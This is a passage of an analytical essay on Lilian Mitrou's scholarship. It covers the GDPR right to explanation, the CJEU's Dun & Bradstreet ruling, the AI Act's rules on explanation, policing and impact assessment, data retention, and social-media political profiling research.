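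Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation only in a non-binding recital, although Parliament had wanted it in the article. They read the binding provisions as requiring information about how a system works in general. A notice under Articles 13 and 14 usually comes before the decision, so it cannot give the reasons for that decision. This was a strong argument from the text, and Mitrou's study does not answer it in detail.

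Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued the same year, on more practical grounds, that an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Few applicants have the time or expertise to use one, and a person who sees only her own case cannot tell whether the bank treats a whole group unfairly. They put more hope in duties on those who build and use the systems, including impact assessments, which Mitrou also relies on.

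Other critics worried about the GDPR's effect on AI. Matthew Humerick thought it would restrain the technology's most useful features, autonomy and automation. Nick Wallace objected that an algorithm can find a correlation but cannot explain it. If every decision needed an explanation, companies might have to give up some accurate models.

Mitrou replies that an explanation has to let the person understand why she received a particular decision, but need not open the "black box". Mitrou relies on a paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell that proposed "counterfactual" explanations, which state what would have changed the result. The bank would tell the applicant, for instance, that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been €2,000 lower. It could also disclose the variables used, the quality of the data, the margin of error and the part humans played.

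This largely answers the technical objection, because a bank can find such a counterfactual by changing the inputs and running the model again. It is less effective against discrimination, because several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and a bank could mention the applicant's debts but leave out her postcode.

Vorras and Mitrou developed the idea as a possible right to "functional explainability" in *Unboxing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They accept that individuals often cannot evaluate complex systems and need not learn to. People can rely on experts and courts, which have greater powers to investigate, and different groups should get different amounts of information. This partly answers Edwards and Veale, since a regulator can look for patterns across thousands of applicants.

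### The court's answer in 2025

The CJEU resolved much of the legal dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. Yet the agency sent her a score indicating very good credit, and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

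The CJEU found a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It based this right on Article 15, which lets people request information about the use of their data, and used Recital 71 to interpret it. Wachter and her co-authors were right that a recital alone would be a weak foundation, but the court did not accept their narrow reading of the binding text. Mitrou reached the right result, although her study relied mainly on the recital and the duties to inform.

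The ruling also supports her view of what an explanation should contain. A court-appointed expert had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step was sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its system, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

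A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. This disclosure procedure resembles Vorras and Mitrou's idea of giving different groups different degrees of access.

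Edwards and Veale's practical doubt remains, because few people would litigate for years over a phone contract. An Austrian court had already found in the woman's favour in October 2019, but the CJEU did not rule until more than five years later, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right found in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers decisions within Article 22. If a loan officer genuinely reviews the score and refuses the loan, the applicant may be unable to use this right. Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, reduces this gap. It applies to decisions based on the output of most kinds of AI system that the act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if the decision is not solely automated. A person may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her that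 she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the AI Act makes the right to an explanation binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had found no binding article of this kind in the GDPR. *The Right to Explanation*, a paper in Maastricht University's research collection, finds innovative potential in Article 86 but also structural problems. Article 86 requires the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but a bank that buys its scores may not know how the supplier calculated them. The CJEU had identified the same problem in SCHUFA. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it supplements the GDPR.

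### Human control in government

Public authorities have to justify their decisions under administrative law as well as data protection law. Suppose the lender is a public fund for families in hardship, and the law lets its officials make allowances for unusual circumstances, a freedom lawyers call discretion. In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) examined how much discretion officials need to keep when AI helps them decide. They compared uses of AI with the legal requirements of predictability, equal treatment, justification and accountability, drawing on existing research and European examples rather than an experiment of their own.

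They accept full automation only where the law leaves little or no discretion and there is no reason to expect harm to individuals or groups. For example, a program could check whether a family's income is below a fixed limit. Germany already restricts fully automated administrative decisions to cases where a law permits them and the authority has no discretion. Officials need more control when important facts are unstructured or unknown in advance, when it is unclear which law applies, or when they must balance competing rights. A mother's letter explaining that she has just left a violent partner may matter greatly to the fund, but a model trained on past applications may be unable to take it into account.

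Mitrou and colleagues also want human control over the data. They cite an authority that found more errors in tax declarations from people with recently issued identity numbers. Most of those people were immigrants, so a model using the number could single out immigrants without any data on nationality. Frequent changes in the law led one public body to abandon an AI tool for housing benefit, because it could not estimate incomes in advance. A system that keeps learning may also treat two identical families differently if it assesses them a few months apart.

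According to the paper, officials must control the input data, the processing and the results, and must be free to depart from the system's suggestion if they can give sound reasons. For this they need to know the algorithm, the legislation and the case in front of them. The authority remains responsible for the outcome even when it has little influence over how the system behaves.

The main weakness of this solution is that people are not very good at catching a machine's mistakes. Mitrou and colleagues acknowledge this, citing an experiment by Janssen and others in which even experienced participants missed some of the wrong suggestions made by simple rule-based algorithms. Explanations combined with experience helped. They therefore propose training and a second reviewer, but concede that some mistakes may be unavoidable.

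*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, a study of law in the EU, the United States and Spain, accepts more use of AI in discretionary decisions. It finds no general ban on such use and considers AI useful where discretion involves correlations, such as predicting which families will fall into arrears. It still requires limits to ensure that officials decide carefully and give reasons, and that courts can review their decisions. The two papers differ less than they first appear, since Mitrou and colleagues also allow AI to make predictions and recommendations in such cases.

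The law's effect depends heavily on whether authorities will pay for the control it requires. Mitrou and colleagues note that governments may introduce automated systems to cut costs and staff. A fund that dismisses half its caseworkers after buying the software will have fewer people with time to read the letters it receives.

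## Surveillance, online manipulation and the AI Act

Surveillance can harm people even when nobody makes a decision about them that they could contest, such as refusing them a loan, because people who expect to be watched may speak, associate and choose differently. Mitrou made this argument about phone and internet records in *Communications Data Retention* (2007), twelve years before her study of AI and the GDPR. She treated privacy as a condition for making independent decisions, communicating freely and taking part in society, so its loss harms democracy as well as the individual.

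### Storing everyone's communications data

Mitrou was writing about the Data Retention Directive, which the EU passed in 2006 after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when, for how long, with what equipment and from where, but not what they said. Police could use them to investigate serious crime, as defined by each member state.

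The police had a reasonable case for data retention, because call records can link suspected conspirators and a phone's location can confirm or disprove an alibi. Companies would otherwise delete most of this data after billing, so detectives who learned of a crime months later might find nothing. Mitrou accepted that the data were valuable, but objected to storing everyone's. Legislators had not shown that existing powers were inadequate, and she cited research by the German provider T-Online that police needed only 0.0004% of the retained data. At that rate, companies must store a great deal of information about innocent people for each record the police need, though retention can still be useful because a single record may solve a murder.

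She also doubted that these records are less revealing than the content of a conversation. The web address of a search can include the search terms, such as a query about AIDS treatment. Computers can sort call records and search them for patterns.

Mitrou applies the German census judgment of 1983 to communications records, arguing that storing them can inhibit people's behaviour even if no official ever looks at the records. This is a legal argument, and she does not measure the effect. Some later evidence supports her. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American mass surveillance became news, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

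Mitrou preferred data preservation. Under the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, police working on a particular case can order a company to preserve existing data for up to 90 days, and can renew the order. This mainly affects people already under investigation. But a company can't preserve data it has already deleted, which was the main reason the police wanted retention.

In April 2014 the CJEU annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that the data could help fight serious crime, but found the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary. It covered people with no connection to crime and did not adequately limit official access. The judges also thought such storage was likely to make people feel under constant surveillance, which was close to Mitrou's argument. In 2016 the court held that national laws may not impose general retention to fight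 crime either.

Later rulings gave governments back some freedom. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. It also allowed states fighting serious crime to target retention at particular groups or places, freeze existing data, and store everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The law now permits more than the preservation model Mitrou favoured, but much less than the directive did.

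According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, the Commission is seeking new EU rules on data retention. Digital Freedom Fund's *Mass surveillance of electronic communications metadata* notes that Greece never revised its 2011 data retention law after the directive was struck down. Homo Digitalis is challenging that law before the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, and has complained to the Commission.

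### Profiling people from their YouTube activity

From 2013 Mitrou studied what others could learn from the information people publish about themselves. She worked with Miltiadis Kandias, Vasilis Stavrou and Dimitris Gritzalis, information security researchers at the Athens University of Economics and Business. The group collected public data on 12,964 Greek YouTube users, including 207,377 videos and 2,043,362 comments, from November 2005 to October 2012. They used this dataset in two papers, one warning against profiling and the other proposing it.

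In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kandias, Mitrou and colleagues built a tool for inferring people's political views as a warning, a deliberate "horror story". A sociologist labelled sample comments as radical (centre-left to far left), conservative (centre-right to far right) or neutral, and the software learned to label the rest. The best version classified 87% of test comments correctly. The tool then classified each video by its comments. Each political comment added one point to its side, plus its share of all the likes and minus its share of all the dislikes. For example, a radical comment with 90 of 150 likes and 10 of 40 dislikes added 1 + 0.6 − 0.25 = 1.35 points to the radical side. The tool then combined each person's comments, uploads, favourites and playlists, giving most weight to the comments.

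The tool assigned a political leaning to about half the users, although only 2% of the comments were political. A single political comment or video could be enough to classify someone. The 87% is therefore weak evidence of how often the tool was right about a person. It is also high largely because so many comments were neutral, as the paper acknowledges. When the software labelled a test comment conservative, it was wrong in almost a quarter of cases. The tool could do harm despite such errors, because an employer who wanted to avoid "radicals" might never check its results.

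EU law gives data about political opinions special protection unless people have manifestly made it public. Kandias and colleagues warn that users often misjudge how many people can see what they post, and that mass profiling could lead them to censor themselves. Yet in their own study they sorted thousands of people by their politics without asking them. They replaced usernames with codes, but conceded that someone might still identify a user by searching for the text of a comment.

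The other paper, *Can we trust this user?* (Kandias, Stavrou and colleagues, 2013), addressed insider threats, meaning trusted employees who misuse their access to a computer system. Mitrou and her co-authors looked for hostility to the police and authority, which earlier research had linked to such employees. Their software classified 81% of test comments correctly and flagged 37% of the users.

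That figure is a strong argument against using the method widely, because in a workforce that resembled these users it would flag about 370 of every 1,000 people. The software found hostile comments by only about 1,400 of the 4,850 users it flagged. It flagged the others because of videos they had uploaded or saved, and it classified those videos by the comments beneath them, so a stranger's remark could count against someone. The researchers admit that this can be unfair. They checked by hand that the flagged users expressed hostility, but did not test whether any had harmed an employer.

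Kandias and colleagues wanted to restrict the method to exceptional cases, such as choosing security officers or senior decision-makers for critical infrastructure. They suggested applying it only to shortlisted candidates, with their explicit consent, or on the orders of a trusted third party. An employer should first look for a less intrusive method, and even an effective method may be unacceptable in a democracy. Consent is a weak safeguard, because a candidate who refuses may not be hired. The paper itself mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

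A related experiment on Twitter relied on an even longer chain of assumptions. In *History of Information*, Gritzalis, Kandias and colleagues (2014) describe measuring the activity and influence of 41,818 Greek users. They reasoned that very intense use may indicate narcissism, and that narcissists are more likely to become malicious insiders. But most of the users with the highest activity scores were celebrities or news media. The paper presents the experiment as a "horror story" in one place and a "success story" in another.

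In *Profiling online social networks users*, Kandias, Mitrou and colleagues (2017) later wrote that extracting political beliefs automatically was "potentially trivial". They described social networks as an "omniopticon", in which the many watch the many. Extracting these beliefs has become easier since then, because a general language model can classify comments without examples labelled by a sociologist.

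### What platforms choose to show

Platforms use similar profiles to decide what people see. In an interview with WIRED Greece published on 6 November 2026, *Πώς τα bots και τα deepfakes διαβρώνουν τη δημοκρατία* ("How bots and deepfakes erode democracy"), Mitrou described a vicious circle in which a platform builds a profile of a user, selects material to match it, and learns more from the user's reactions. "The algorithm always chooses," she said. After writing about Iran, she began to see advertisements for Muslim clothing, which she attributed to the word "Iran". Her example illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it, since advertisers choose their audiences in many ways.

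She called endless scrolling a typical example of addictive design, and said that the EU still has much to do about it, especially on very large platforms. The main EU law here, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create and to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, breached the act.

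Mitrou also supports barring minors from social networks. She compared this with driving, where the law rightly refuses a fifteen-year-old a licence even if a parent thinks the child drives very well. The comparison explains why she would not leave the decision to each family. It is less helpful on enforcement, because a platform can exclude children only by checking or estimating its users' ages. Depending on the method, adults might have to give up some of the online anonymity that Mitrou defended in 2007. Greek law already lets fifteen-year-olds consent to online services' use of their data, so a ban covering them would deny them some of the services they can now consent to.

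Mitrou recalled an example of political manipulation from the public consultation on Greece's 2010 citizenship law, which she had helped to draft. By her account, about 9,000 of some 10,000 comments were identical, and she believes they came from Golden Dawn, a far-right party. She said the comments "created a climate", and that fake accounts now do the same in more sophisticated ways. Identical comments are good evidence of a coordinated campaign, but real supporters can also paste a prepared text.

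Her more recent example was Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024. Mitrou told WIRED Greece that fake accounts on TikTok created the climate while the recommender system made the content visible, and that this was why the election was annulled. A French government agency partly confirms her account of how the content spread. According to Eunews, the agency found that outsiders had used coordinated real and fake interactions to manipulate TikTok's algorithm into promoting it. Her explanation of the annulment is too simple, however. VSquare reports that the court relied on unequal conditions between the candidates and other irregularities, and did not address the influence on the elections themselves.

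### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act covers manipulation only in serious cases. It bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour substantially, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary recommender system would not easily meet that test. For other uses of AI, the act's duties depend mainly on the purpose of the system:

| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
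|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; guessing workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell the system for this purpose or use it in this way |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; credit scoring; police lie detectors | The supplier must control risks, check data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to learn that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
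| Other | Spam filters; most video games | Hardly any duties under the act |

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, and are stricter for the most powerful ones.

How the act treats the YouTube tools depends on these definitions. The act bans systems that infer someone's political opinions from biometric data, such as their face, but this ban does not cover inferring them from comments. But an employer who used the insider-threat software to assess job candidates would be using a high-risk system. The GDPR would apply in both cases.

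The limits on police face recognition are among the act's most disputed provisions. In principle, police may not use live remote identification in public places, for example by comparing everyone who crosses a square with a list of wanted people. A member state may allow it by law for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
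- preventing an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage is allowed as a high-risk use, with its own conditions.

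### Mitrou on policing under the act

Mitrou assessed these rules in "Freedom in the algorithmic age", her article in *Από τον Τάλω στο Matrix* ("From Talos to the Matrix"), a supplement to the newspaper Τα Νέα published on 2 August 2025. The supplement has contributions from nine experts and was edited by ELIAMEP, the think tank she advises. She argues that AI changes surveillance through its scale, its speed and how precisely it can target people. It can also turn unconnected data into predictions about them. She understands why governments want to prevent threats, but warns that prevention can lead to disproportionate interference with people's rights and autonomy.

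Mitrou presents the act as the EU's attempt to reconcile freedom with security, and she accepts in principle the use of AI against crime. She explains each ban by the value it protects. The act forbids police to rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, because people should be judged by what they actually do. The ban on live identification protects the freedom and anonymity that people should normally enjoy in public. The ban on collecting images indiscriminately from the internet is meant to prevent mass surveillance and the feeling of being under it. She describes this last ban as applying to law enforcement databases, but the act's wording also covers face recognition databases that private companies build for other customers.

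Mitrou emphasises that police may use the exceptions only after weighing the effects on people's rights, and with safeguards such as a court's permission. She does not regard the exceptions as loopholes that defeat the bans, but she considers the balance precarious, especially because AI can be opaque, unpredictable and discriminatory. She thinks maintaining it depends on detailed legislation, supervision and what the police do in practice. She concludes that the purpose of protection in a democracy is freedom, which should not be given up to achieve it.

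Other contributors to Τα Νέα identify weaknesses that her article does not discuss. Fereniki Panagopoulou, a law professor at Panteion University, thinks "national security" is a vague ground for biometric surveillance and wants it interpreted narrowly. This matters because the act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security. She also argues that a clear law that helps the police may be better than a lax one that leaves them relying on makeshift solutions, such as private individuals' illegal cameras.

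Michalis Kritikos warns that predictive policing software trained on old crime records sends officers back to the same districts. The officers then record more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. The ban on predicting crime from profiles does little to prevent this, because it applies only to predictions about individuals and not to forecasts about places. Kritikos also reports that many police forces have abandoned PRECOBS, a crime prediction program, so poor results may limit the use of such tools even when the law permits them.

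### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Mitrou's article mentions an assessment of the consequences among the conditions for using high-risk systems. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private bodies providing public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, who may be affected and what harm could result. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

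The assessment covers rights beyond data protection, such as equality and access to a court. An organisation that has already done a DPIA can build on it. But the authority does not have to approve the assessment before the organisation starts using the system, and most private employers do not have to do one, even for software that ranks job applicants. They may still need a DPIA under the GDPR.

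The AI Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as policing, employment and credit, including the rights assessment, were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because technical standards were not ready. Police forces and banks may therefore not have to carry out the assessment from the date in the 2024 text. Mitrou's article appeared before the proposal and does not discuss the delay.

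### Between the act's critics

Some critics reject grading AI by risk. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, because people's rights should not depend on a company's estimate of how likely it is to violate them. In 2024 it called the final act a failure for human rights, and objected in particular to its exceptions for police and migration authorities. Mitrou shares the concern about surveillance but does not reject risk grading. In Τα Νέα she calls assessing and managing risks a major duty of the state, within limits set by the constitution and EU law. The main limits she names are a clear legal basis and proportionality.

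Her approach is more workable for the police, who may have good reason to search a station for an abducted child. It also relies more on the institutions that apply the exceptions. If a judge approved every request, the ban would remain in law but be ineffective, and Mitrou does not explain in her article how to prevent this.

Industry critics think the act is too demanding. In July 2025, a month before Mitrou's article, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the act's main duties for two years. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules would make European firms less competitive. Her article is about policing and does not discuss the costs to companies. But she insists on safeguards and supervision where the state uses AI against individuals, and a pause in the high-risk duties would also delay some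 of these.
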